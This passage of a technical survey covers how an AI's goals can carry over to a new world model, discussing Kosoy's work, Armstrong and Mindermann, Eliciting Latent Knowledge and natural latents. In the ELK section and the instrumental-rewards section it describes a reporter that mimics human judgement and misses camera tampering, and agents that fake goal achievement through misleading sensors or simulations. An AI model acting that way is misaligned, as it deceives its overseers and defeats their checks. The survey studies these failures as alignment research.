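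The agent also needs a probability for each string, which it gets from the *universal prior* that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. This prior is defined using a computer that can run any program and receives random bits as input. The prior probability that a universe begins with a given string is the probability that the computer's output begins with that string. A program of *k* bits contributes 2⁻ᵏ, so strings with short programs are more probable.

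Suppose a program P generates a description of our universe in terms of particles. If the agent applies *f* to this description, it will probably find no gliders. But suppose someone in this universe is running the Game of Life on a laptop, and a 50-bit program can extract the laptop's cells from the description in the format that *f* requires. P followed by the extractor is also a program, and its output contains gliders. This longer program has 2⁻⁵⁰ times the weight of P. The agent can affect the laptop, so it has a reason to make gliders there.

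If another extractor takes 53 bits, its gliders count for an eighth as much. The agent's expected utility includes both decodings, so the agent doesn't choose between them. An extractor that found gliders in the grain of a wooden plank would have to contain much of the pattern itself, so its weight would be tiny.

Kosoy's follow-up, *The Role of Physics in UDT*, connects this to changes of theory. An agent that has adopted a physical theory can approximate its expected utility by a sum over short, fast programs that re-encode the theory's universe, each weighted by its length. Each program works as a translation map. If the theory and the utility function both describe the Game of Life but encode it differently, Kosoy expects the program that converts one encoding into the other to dominate the agent's decisions. Programs whose gliders don't depend on the agent's actions add the same amount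 to every option, so they don't affect which option it chooses.

Kosoy thinks a utility function for human preferences would have a similar form, with an innate model of people and their emotions in place of the Game of Life. An agent with this function would care about anything that a short program can decode into such a model, including biological humans and computer emulations of their brains.

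The universal prior also weakens the goal's time discount, which the goal's author may not have wanted. With β = ½, a glider 1,000 steps in the future originally counted for 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ as much as one now. But a short program can delete the first 1,000 steps of a universe and output a string that begins with the later glider. If that program is 20 bits long, the glider counts for about 2⁻²⁰. Kosoy accepts that the agent will care about the distant future however steep its original discount was. One commenter wondered why anyone should care more about times that are easy to specify than about other times just as far away.

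### Weights that evidence cannot correct

Kosoy argues that the arbitrary choice of encoding *f* hardly matters. Switching to another encoding changes the weights by a factor of at most about 2ᴷ, where K is the description length of the conversion between the two. A conversion that swaps full and empty cells, for example, can be described in a few bits. Kosoy compares this factor to the effect of choosing a different universal computer, an effect that becomes negligible for agents with a lot of evidence.

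Another commenter objected that this is true of beliefs but not of utilities. Suppose the correct hypothesis starts with 1/1,024 of its rival's weight but gives each observation twice the probability. After ten observations the two have equal weight, and after twenty the correct hypothesis is ahead by 1,024 to 1. Sterkenburg gives a general version of this result. If the loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability given to what happened, a mixture that gives some predictor a weight of 2⁻ᴷ has a total loss at most K bits greater than that predictor's, on any data. A bad initial weight therefore adds a limited amount to the agent's loss over its whole life.

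Two maps that preserve predictions equally well give every observation the same probability, so no evidence can change their relative weights. In the earlier example of two hidden bits, the candidate maps are "first bit" and "second bit". In a language that reads lists from the front, "first bit" might take 100 bits to describe and "second bit" 103, because the second map needs an extra instruction to move along the list. A stack-based language takes the last item first, so it might reverse these lengths.

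| | Language that reads from the front | Language that uses a stack |
|---|---|---|
| Length of "first bit" | 100 | 103 |
| Length of "second bit" | 103 | 100 |
| Ratio of their weights | 8 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Average utility of state 10 | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Average utility of state 01 | 1/9 | 8/9 |

An agent that can keep only one of the bits at 1 will choose the first bit in one language and the second bit in the other. It would do the same if it used the shorter map instead of averaging. The ratio is still 8 to 1 after a million observations.

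Kosoy replied that the agent's actions would have similar effects on the number of gliders under any reasonable encoding. The commenter answered that someone could design an encoding to make the agent take almost any silly action, and that the encoding's description need not be much longer than the action's. Kosoy agreed that the weights depend on the encoding, but said they depend on it no more strongly than on the choice of universal computer. This seems right, but it leaves open how arbitrary both choices are.

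Elsewhere in the discussion, Kosoy wrote that the choice of universal prior is as arbitrary as the choice of utility function, and suggested that perhaps only their product is meaningful. If so, choosing the language is part of choosing the goal, and a designer who chose a stack for convenience would also have decided, perhaps without noticing, which hidden bit the agent should care about.

The success of simplicity in science gives little support for choosing the simplest map. Sterkenburg argues that the universal prior predicts well because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and doubts that its preference for simple ones adds anything to the explanation. Even if that preference does help with prediction, using it to choose a translation would need a separate argument, because maps that fit equally well make no further predictions to test.

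The commenter who raised the objection also suggested a method that would take evidence into account. The program that predicts the agent's observations would be able to call a ready-made Game of Life simulator. If the simulator makes the predictor shorter, the way the predictor uses it can show where the Game of Life occurs in the world. But the predictor may include its own simulator instead, especially if the real game differs slightly from the ready-made one, for example because cosmic rays disturb the computer. The commenter proposed making the ready-made simulator faster to call, or giving it information unavailable elsewhere, but thought both remedies had serious flaws. The method also doesn't help to choose between the two hidden bits, since neither helps to predict anything.

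### Near ties between symmetric maps

Two maps often have nearly the same description length, because any simple symmetry of the old model produces such a pair. If P is an automorphism of the old model, a program for Pφ can run the program for φ and then one for P. The two maps' description lengths therefore differ by at most about the description length of P or of its inverse, whichever is longer. For example, "opposite of the first bit" needs only one more instruction than "first bit", although it reverses the goal.

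In the ring of four identical rooms, the shortest map probably pairs rooms a, b, c and d with rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. It is shortest only because someone happened to start lettering the new rooms at a particular place. De Blanc required that renaming the states change nothing, but description length depends on the names because a program works with them. A simplicity rule can therefore select one of several symmetric maps when rules based on structure cannot. For the same reason, its selection carries little information about the goal.

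More complicated symmetries are easier to reject. If a model contains 100 interchangeable objects, a typical reordering of them takes about 525 bits to specify. But swapping two of them takes only about 12 bits, plus a few instructions, and can redirect a goal about one of those two.

Stoica's shifts of a quantum state divide in the same way. For ten two-state parts, a typical shift contains 1,023 numbers, which take more than 10,000 bits at ten bits each, so a preference for simplicity rules out most of his "alternative realities". The one-hour shift has a much shorter description, because a program can apply the Hamiltonian that the agent already has. Counting running time as well as length would penalise this shift further, since the program must simulate an hour of the world's history.

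### Splitting behaviour into goals and errors

Choosing the simplest map can also erase the goal. With the two hidden bits, the equal mixture of all four exact maps gives every state a utility of ½. Its program doesn't need to read the new bits, so it is probably shorter than the program for "first bit". The agent can exclude this mixture by accepting only maps that send each new state to a single old one, but it needs a reason other than simplicity to adopt that rule.

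Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found the same difficulty in a related problem, which is to work out what a person wants from what they do. People make mistakes, so an explanation of their behaviour needs two parts: a *reward function*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Many pairs of planner and reward function still fit perfectly. Here are five of them for someone who often buys chocolate:

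| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly sensible, with some biases | Values chocolate, among other things | The person likes chocolate but sometimes overpays |
| Produces this behaviour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | The person never makes a mistake |
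| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | The person always makes the worst choice |
| The first planner, but applied to the negative of any reward | The negative of the first reward function | The person hates chocolate and pursues the opposite of their goals |

The second, third and fourth pairs are degenerate, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that they are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour. Applying the simplest pair's planner to its reward function gives that behaviour, and a few more instructions turn the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most the length of those instructions. The fifth pair is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two changes of sign.

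These results require a language in which the extra instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the program for the right pair is a single 0 and all the others are extremely long. But this would build the answer into the language.

They also conjecture, without proof, that the right pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the right pair would have to account for that difference. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and one person may give different answers at different times, so choosing a pair adds information that isn't in the behaviour.

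The shortest way to describe a person's behaviour may be to describe their goals and biases, in which case the right pair could be as simple as the degenerate ones, or slightly simpler. That would still not help to distinguish the right pair from its negative, and an agent that chose the negative would work against everything the person wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share some of these, because people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. One attempt from around that time, which they call promising, makes such an assumption by starting with a planner that is rational apart from random noise. It then adjusts the planner to fit the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases.

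### Reporting what a model knows

A map can also be simple because it translates a person's beliefs about the world instead of the world itself. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People choose the sequence whose forecast looks best. But the diamond would also look safe if the actions replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera, so people need a second part, the *reporter*, to report whether the diamond is really there.

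The predictor and the people have different models of the world, so the reporter has to translate between them. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Christiano and colleagues compare two possible reporters. The *direct translator* uses a translation map. Suppose people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor represents what is at every point in space. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of the three descriptions applies. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the actions and the forecast video.

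People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. If they are right in all these cases, both reporters answer every training question correctly. If they make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training answers better, because it reproduces those mistakes. The two reporters disagree when the system finds a form of tampering that people can't detect, which is when an honest answer matters most.

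A preference for simplicity would select the direct translator only if its program is shorter than the human simulator's. The translation may be very short if the two models are similar, but it has to grow as the predictor's model becomes less like the human one. The human simulator only has to describe how people draw conclusions from videos. If that takes a million bits, a preference for simplicity would select a direct translator that takes half a million, but not one that takes two million because the predictor's model is stranger. The preference would therefore fail in the most severe ontological crises. An agent that used the human simulator to translate its goal could also achieve the goal by giving people misleading evidence, which is a new version of the delusion box.

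Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of training the reporter to prefer honest answers when the data fit both reporters, and concluded that none was sufficient in the worst case. Better data may not solve the problem either. One of their ideas is to change the human model in whatever way would most improve people's predictions, and let people answer the training questions with the improved model. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", in which case people would have to translate it before they could answer. Christiano and colleagues think people who could study such a model might easily recognise the correct translation once they saw it, but they want a description of how this would work.

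The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Some proposals contained ideas or counterexamples new to the organisation, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The research group EleutherAI also worked on the problem. According to its project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common approach to finding out what a model knows is some form of asking it. Asking alone can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator on questions whose answers people can check, because both give the same answers.

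## Defining values on predictive states or on computations

Choosing the simplest map requires choosing a programming language, and the agent cannot learn from evidence which language is right. The agent could avoid choosing a map if its goal referred only to something that every world model contains. The two main candidates are the observations that would follow from each possible course of action and the computations that the universe runs.

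A goal defined on predictive states resembles a goal defined on sensor readings, which an agent can achieve by warming the thermometer instead of the room. But a goal on predictive states depends on what the agent would observe if it took an action, even if it never takes it. Paperclips in a closed drawer can count because the agent would see them if it opened the drawer.

### Histories with the same future

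Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group together histories that give the same probabilities for what comes next, and call each group a *causal state*. They mean "causal" only in the weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another. Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s. After a 1 it always prints 0, and after a 0 it prints either symbol with equal probability. The probabilities for everything it will print from then on depend only on the last symbol, so the machine has two causal states, one for histories ending in 0 and one for histories ending in 1.

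Causal states predict the future as well as complete histories do, and no other states do this with less information. In the long run, the machine's last symbol is 0 two thirds of the time, so recording its causal state takes 0.92 bits on average (the entropy of the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3). Recording the last two symbols would take 1.58 bits and would not improve the predictions. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes the causal states as the coarsest division of histories that captures all the available information about the observations.

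Causal states are also unique. According to *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, any set of states that predicts as well as the causal states and is as small must correspond one-to-one to them, except on a set of histories with probability zero. Two correct models of the machine may use different states with different names, but we can match their causal states by the futures those states predict. The measure of size also doesn't depend on the choice of programming language.

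An agent also needs to know how its actions affect the future. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends causal states to processes that receive inputs, which can represent actions. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the most detailed treatment of goals.

### States defined by experiments

Kosoy's *instrumental states* are predictive states for an agent with a fixed set of actions and observations. She defines them recursively. There is only one zero-step state, because there is nothing to predict. A one-step state gives the probability of each observation after each action. A two-step state does the same, and also gives the one-step state that follows each action and observation. Continuing without end gives the full instrumental states, each of which completely describes how an environment would respond to the agent.

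Suppose the agent has two buttons, A and B, and a light that turns green or red. A one-step state consists of two numbers, the probability *p* of green after pressing A and the probability *q* of green after pressing B. The possible states form a square. At the corner (1, 0), for example, A always gives green and B always gives red.

The centre of the square, (½, ½), is an equal mixture of (0, 0) and (1, 1), and also of (0, 1) and (1, 0). With one step left, the agent can press only one button. Whichever button it presses, the light is green half the time in both mixtures, so no experiment can distinguish them. Kosoy concludes that a reward must give them the same value, since otherwise it would depend on something in the model that nobody could observe.

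She therefore requires rewards to be *affine*, meaning that the reward of a mixture is the average of the rewards of its parts. On the square, the only such rewards have the form *a* + *bp* + *cq*. For instance, an agent cannot want the two buttons to have the same effect, because a reward of 1 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0 at the other corners would give the centre two values, 1 and 0. The agent could have this goal if it could press both buttons without the first press changing the wiring, because the two mixtures would then predict different results.

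Rewards must also be continuous, so differences in the far future can have only a small effect. Kosoy proves that continuous affine rewards are exactly the ones that an experiment can estimate. For any such reward, there is a procedure that is certain to end and a way to score its results so that the expected score equals the reward of the world's state when the procedure began. If the reward is *p* − *q*, the agent can toss a coin to choose a button, then score 2 for green after A, −2 for green after B and 0 for red. The expected score is ½ × 2*p* − ½ × 2*q* = *p* − *q*. For rewards that depend on the whole future, the proof breaks the reward into a series of corrections, each needing a longer experiment, and the procedure picks one at random to measure.

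The experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maximizer that uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening the shutter shows the metal but also makes the machinery ruin it. The agent can open the shutter occasionally to learn which lever movements make paperclips, and keep it closed the rest of the time. Its reward comes from the paperclips it would have seen if the shutter had been open.

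Another of her examples is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It sees every ball perfectly but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it has to learn how the balls behave before it can evaluate any arrangement. The reward doesn't depend on the names "gold" and "silver", so it still applies if a new model uses different names. Each of the new model's states predicts the results of all experiments, and these predictions determine that state's reward.

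### Why this removes automorphisms

Two states of a model are equivalent if they have the same instrumental state, meaning that they give the same probabilities for all future observations under every plan of action. If no two states of a model are equivalent, its only automorphism is the identity.

To prove this, let *g* be an automorphism and *s* any state. Since *g* preserves the dynamics, moving from *s* to *s*₁ under any action is exactly as probable as moving from *g*(*s*) to *g*(*s*₁) under the same action. Since *g* preserves observations, each observation is equally likely in *s*₁ and *g*(*s*₁). So *g* pairs each path from *s* with a path from *g*(*s*) that has the same probability and produces the same observations with the same probabilities. Summing over all paths shows that every sequence of observations is as probable from *s* as from *g*(*s*), whatever plan the agent follows,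 so *s* and *g*(*s*) are equivalent. If no two different states are equivalent, *g*(*s*) must equal *s* for every state *s*.

The same reasoning applies when the new model has more states than the old one. If a map preserves predictions and takes each new state to a single old state, each new state must predict the same future as the old state it maps to. When no two old states predict the same future, there is at most one such map.

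Probabilistic maps can still differ. If the old model's states are the corners of the square, a new state at the centre can translate to an even chance of (0, 0) and (1, 1) or to an even chance of (0, 1) and (1, 0). But an affine reward gives both translations the same expected value, so the agent doesn't need to choose between them.

### Goals that disappear

Some goals can't be expressed when values are defined on predictive states. In the ring of four identical rooms, every room leads to the same predictions about the future, so all four have the same instrumental state and "be in room 1" has no meaning. If rooms 2 and 4 have lamps, an agent can want to be in a dark room, but not specifically in room 1 or room 3.

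Kosoy partly avoids this with *semi-instrumental* rewards, which may also depend on the agent's history. An agent in the ring could then want to be in the room where it started, and count its clockwise steps to know when it is there. But if it forgets the count, it may never be able to estimate its reward again. Kosoy also points out that any behaviour is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward, so having such a reward is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal.

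Kosoy thinks it reasonable to exclude goals that no experiment could bear on. In her example, the world has two hidden states, worth 0 and 1, and the agent always observes the same thing. Under one hypothesis, the first action leads to the good state and the second to the bad one. Another hypothesis reverses this. The agent can never learn which hypothesis is true, so if it starts out undecided it will always expect an average reward of ½, while an agent that knew the truth would get 1. She compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition makes no difference to anything. Caring about people in Africa is different, because Alice could in principle find out how they are.

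This is a good defence in the case of the Monster, but it is less convincing for people too far away for any experiment to reach, whose suffering would not count either.

Instrumental rewards also solve only part of the delusion problem. An agent that covers its camera with a picture of paperclips can still remove the picture, so its state differs from one with real paperclips, and a reward based on a careful enough experiment will reflect the difference. But if the agent could seal itself forever inside a perfect simulation of a world full of paperclips, every experiment it could perform there would give the same results as in a real one. The two situations would be the same instrumental state and so have the same reward.

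Kosoy discusses a similar difficulty with the agent's own death. If the agent receives the same special observation forever after it dies, whatever it does, then all deaths lead to the same instrumental state and have the same reward. A bodyguard robot could not prefer a death that saves its client to one that doesn't, because the difference appears only after the robot dies.

One remedy is to treat the dead agent as a ghost that can still observe the world but cannot act. Kosoy considers this very fragile. Another is to allow many identical-looking dead states with different rewards, which brings back unobservable rewards and gives up any guarantee that the agent will learn to do well. She prefers a third approach, in which a living agent has an instrumental reward and an outside adviser helps it avoid irreversible mistakes. Rewards after death could then be arbitrary, and the agent would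 in effect trust the adviser about when to sacrifice itself. She expects that a guarantee could be proved for this arrangement but does not prove one.

### Starting from a goal in one model

An agent with an instrumental reward never has an ontological crisis as long as its actions and observations stay the same. But most goals are first defined in one particular model. In the closing discussion of *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy asks how to turn such a goal into an instrumental reward. The old model assigns values only to its own states and their mixtures, and the new model may contain states that are neither.

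The room with the status light shows what can go wrong. State 2 of the new model matches an even chance of Cold and Warm for a single observation, but not for two in a row. The table compares three experiments. In each, one can rescale the result to have an expected value of 0 in Cold and 1 in Warm, as the old goal requires.

| Experiment | Probability in Cold | Probability in Warm | Probability in state 2 | Rescaled value of state 2 |
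|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look once, see green | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Look, heat the room, look again, see green both times | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Look, heat the room, look again, see green at least once | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

All three experiments also give state 1 a value of 0 and state 3 a value of 1, but they lead to different choices between state 2 for certain and a fair coin toss between states 1 and 3. The agent is indifferent with the first experiment, as it was under de Blanc's translation, but takes the coin toss with the second and state 2 with the third. Kosoy doesn't know whether de Blanc's method always produces an instrumental reward, and sees no reason why it should.

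She suggests two ways of choosing among the possible extensions. One is to pick the affine function that changes as slowly as possible from state to state. This often leaves several candidates, because the natural measures of distance between instrumental states are more like distance on a grid of streets, where many routes can be equally short, than straight-line distance. The other is to pick the extension whose experiment and scoring rule have the shortest program, which again depends on the choice of programming language.

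A new model can also reveal new actions. The actions that defined the old instrumental states did not include using the magnet that holds one hidden bit in place, so the old reward doesn't cover experiments with magnets and the agent has to extend it again.

### Which computations the universe runs

Kosoy's later proposal, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, does not rely on a fixed set of actions and observations. She developed it with Alexander Appel and explained it to Filan in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent may use a set of probability distributions when it has no basis for choosing one, and plans for the worst distribution in the set. "Physicalism" means that the agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, with the agent as one part of it.

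Each hypothesis can describe physics in its own terms, such as atoms or quantum fields, but it must also include beliefs about what programs output. Programs are the same mathematical objects in every hypothesis. The agent's *loss function*, a utility function with the sign reversed, depends only on which programs the universe runs and what they output.

The *bridge transform* is a procedure for determining which programs the universe is running. It compares what the physical world would be like if a program had one output with what it would be like if the program had another. If the two worlds differ, something in the world depends on the program's output, so the universe is running the program.

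Suppose a program checks whether a large number is prime, and a computer is supposed to print the answer. If the printer always works, the page will read "prime" in one case and "not prime" in the other, so the program is certainly running. If nothing in the world depends on the answer, the two cases look the same and the agent has no evidence that the program is running. If the computer has a 30% chance of failing before it starts and leaving the page blank, the two cases overlap by 0.3, and the program is running with probability at least 0.7.

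This comparison works only if the agent is unsure of the program's output. If the agent already knows the output, it has only one case to consider, and the theory counts the program as running everywhere. So whether a program counts as running depends partly on what the agent knows.

The agent finds itself in the same way. It considers its own program with the sight of a red room as input, and asks whether, under a given hypothesis, the world would look different if the program raised its left hand instead of its right. If so, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. This method doesn't require matching the old model's sensors to the new model's, whereas earlier methods had to assume such a match or find one first.

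The theory also permits goals that instrumental states rule out. An agent can care about a distant stranger or about what happens after its own death, if it can describe what it cares about as a computation. For example, a paperclip maximizer would start with a model of physics in which one can define paperclips, then want the universe to run that model in a state with many paperclips.

The agent still has to choose that model of physics. If its author defined paperclips in terms of classical atoms, the real world may never run the classical program exactly, because quantum mechanics only approximates classical motion. The author would have to decide how close an approximation must be to count.

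Some distinctions also disappear. Filan asked whether ten copies of an agent count for more than one, and Kosoy answered that the number of identical copies is not well defined. If one computer performs every calculation twice to catch errors, it is hard to say whether it runs one copy or two, even though two servers in separate rooms may look like two. In Kosoy's theory, a program either runs on a given input or it doesn't, so an agent that wanted a second, identical simulation of a happy life would gain nothing by starting one. Similarly, an agent in the ring gains nothing by moving to an identical room.

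### A test on quantum theory

Quantum mechanics is a hard test for any proposal of this kind because it is unclear what a quantum state contains. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Szucs, 2024) applies the theory to an agent that measures a quantum system, records the results on a memory tape and acts on them. The agent and the system evolve together without collapse. The Born rule gives the probabilities of the results for each possible measurement of the combined system, but the hypothesis does not specify how the results of different measurements are correlated.

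The bridge transform then determines which histories some copy of the agent experiences. The resulting probabilities differ from the usual ones, which Szucs had hoped to recover exactly. Suppose the agent measures a particle, with two equally likely results. In the textbook account, each result has a probability of ½ of not occurring. In Szucs's model, the probability that no copy of the agent sees a given result is at most about 0.13. Both results can occur, each for a different copy, so the model is a kind of many-worlds theory. Unlike in Everett's theory, some branches may not occur.

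A weaker result does hold. If a set of histories has a total Born probability of *p*, the highest probability that no copy experiences any of them lies between 1 − √(*p*(2 − *p*)) and 1 − *p*. Both bounds approach 1 as *p* approaches 0, and 0 as *p* approaches 1. It is therefore very unlikely that any copy experiences a result with a very low Born probability, and a copy that collects enough data will find that the data fit the Born rule.

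Decisions are similar in that, if the agent can always get from any situation to any other, the lowest average loss per step it can achieve approaches the standard value over a long life. The two values can differ permanently if everything depends on one irreversible outcome. In that case, Szucs's model is more optimistic than the Born rule, because an agent that cares only about its own experiences counts the loss of its best-off copy. So the model doesn't reproduce Wallace's conclusion that an agent should weight branches by squared amplitude in every choice.

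The theory determines how to act in cases where the textbook account does not. In the physicist Eugene Wigner's thought experiment, a friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend assumes that her measurement collapsed the state, her predictions can differ from Wigner's. Szucs considers a friend who wants to influence Wigner's result and must choose how to act based on her own result. Under the theory, she should choose the policy that works best if no collapse has occurred, so she and Wigner no longer disagree.

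These results show that an agent can adopt quantum mechanics without choosing a basis or branch weights if its goal is already about computations. Szucs acknowledges that restating an ordinary goal in this form can be difficult.

### The monotonicity problem

In the original theory, running more programs can never make things worse from the agent's point of view. An agent cannot, for example, want the universe to stop running a program that amounts to a person suffering. Kosoy calls this constraint the *monotonicity principle* and describes it to Filan as the strangest and most controversial part of the framework.

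Any description of the universe may leave out detail, so a finer description could reveal programs that it missed, perhaps in some structure smaller than quantum fields. The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running but never that it is not. Since it plans for the worst case, it acts as though any program it wants to prevent is running anyway.

Suppose one program is a happy life and another is a miserable one, and someone assigns the losses in the second column below. For each row, the agent must consider that the universe may also be running any program not on the list, and uses the worst loss that could result.

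| Programs known to be running | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Happy life only | 0 | 6 |
| Miserable life only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

Under the translated loss, the agent has no reason to end the miserable life, because the loss is 6 whether or not that life continues, as long as the happy life does. The agent also prefers both lives to neither, which reverses their ranking under the intended losses.

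Kosoy told Filan that she had several speculations about how to understand the principle but no good explanation. Ogren's 2025 revision, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, removes the requirement. It therefore allows goals like the one in the table, which resolves the most obvious objection to the original theory. But Szucs's proofs use the original version, and Kosoy notes in a comment on Szucs's post that someone still has to check whether the quantum results hold in the revised one.

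### Whether a simulation is as good as the real thing

Even without monotonicity, the theory assumes that only computations matter. Kosoy says that an agent that accepts this values a thing and a simulation of it equally. Filan asked about two universes, a quantum one that contains a simulation of classical physics and a classical one that contains a simulation of quantum physics. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss function could not really distinguish them. The agent also could not want chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum.

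Kosoy recognises that some people will object to this, but finds it liberating. She sees no reason for people to care less about trees or happy people if they turned out to be living in a simulation. This is similar to Arbital's argument that warmth should keep its value after someone learns what heat is. The argument is persuasive for things like thought and friendship, which might well consist of computation.

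The case for valuing computations is less persuasive for other goals. A commenter on Szucs's post objected that the same information can take different forms, and that "drinking the wine is not reading the label". Suppose someone wants to keep a town's reservoir full. An agent that values the computation could run a detailed simulation of a full reservoir while the real one dried up. Its designer could prevent this by including the townspeople and their thirst in the computation, but would then have to decide how much of the world to include. And someone who wanted the real reservoir to be full for its own sake could not express that goal as a computation.

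The bridge transform determines only which computations are running. Neither it nor physics determines whether a simulated reservoir is as good as a real one, so a designer who states a goal in terms of computations has already chosen something about what the goal means.

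## Natural latents as concepts that every model shares

A designer can leave a goal stated in terms of ordinary things, rather than computations, and ask which of those things every good model has to represent. If temperature is one of them, a goal about temperature can carry over to a new theory. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this works under certain conditions.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Both give the same probability to every combination of observations, but they explain the observations with different latent variables. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be the detailed states of two widely separated chunks of gas in a sealed tank. Alice uses temperature to explain why the chunks resemble each other. Bob has a newer theory, and his latent variable combines the mean kinetic energy of the molecules with the name of the tank's manufacturer. Alice wants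 a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. If Alice's model is the old one and Bob's is the new one, that function is the translation map φ.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Temperature does this for the gas. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one chunk from the positions and speeds of the molecules in a distant chunk. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to be mediators, since a latent that left some of the dependence unexplained would explain the data poorly.

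A latent is *redundant* if each part of the data determines it on its own, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Temperature is approximately redundant because one chunk contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the whole tank's temperature.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. The complete state of the gas is a mediator, and a constant is redundant because its value is known without looking at either chunk. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. It contains all the information that the two chunks share and none that can be learned from only one of them.

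### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The main theorem is that any mediator M determines any redundant variable R. Given the value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both functions equal R, so if R has some value with probability *p* given M, then both functions give that value with probability *p*. Because they are independent, this probability must also be *p*². Since *p* = *p*² only when *p* is 0 or 1, R can have only one value once we know M.

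Real cases need an approximate version. Let H(R|M) be the average uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains after learning M, and let I(X₁;X₂|M) be the information that the two parts still share after we learn M. Then

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

A good mediator nearly determines a nearly redundant variable, because the approximation errors just add. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves it in a few lines of algebra.

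Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which for a coin is the majority result, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first median is almost redundant, because the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of ½, for which either result could be the majority.

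If both redundancy errors are taken as 0.058 bits, the uncertainty that remains about the median after learning the bias is at most about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so one error is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. This example illustrates only one direction of translation. The median is nearly a function of the bias, but it is not a natural latent, because it is the same for 520 heads in the first batch as for 950, although 950 heads give much more information about the second batch.

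### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice's latent, the temperature, is natural. It is then redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob may use any concepts he likes and include irrelevant details such as the manufacturer's name, but the temperature is always a function of his latent.

Conversely, if Alice's mediator is guaranteed to be a function of every mediator Bob might use, it is natural. Bob could use the first chunk itself, Λ_B = X₁, which is a mediator because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. This makes it redundant, and since it is also a mediator, it is natural.

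This argument works only if Alice's latent is a mediator from the start. A commenter in the forum discussion of Wentworth and Lorell pointed out that a constant is also a function of anything Bob might use. The guarantee alone would therefore allow a degenerate latent.

If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other, and the latents' values correspond one to one. If the latents are only approximately natural, each leaves a small, bounded uncertainty about the other. An agent that is unsure whether a rival theory will replace its own can therefore prepare by stating its goals in terms of natural latents.

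For these goals, the map φ is guaranteed to exist and is unique. It must take each value of Bob's latent to the temperature that Alice would calculate from the same gas, so a map that exchanged hot and cold would disagree with the data. This is stronger than the usual identifiability of hidden factors, which may leave their sign or order open. The theorem cannot help with the two hidden bits because no observation reveals them, so neither is redundant.

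### A bit and its noisy copy

An exact natural latent requires a special kind of distribution. Suppose a coin toss decides between red and black, and two players each draw a card of that colour from separate packs. Either card reveals the colour, and once we know the colour, the cards are independent. The possible pairs of cards form two separate blocks, one red and one black. *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural latent* (2025) explains that every exact natural latent has this form, with the latent labelling the block.

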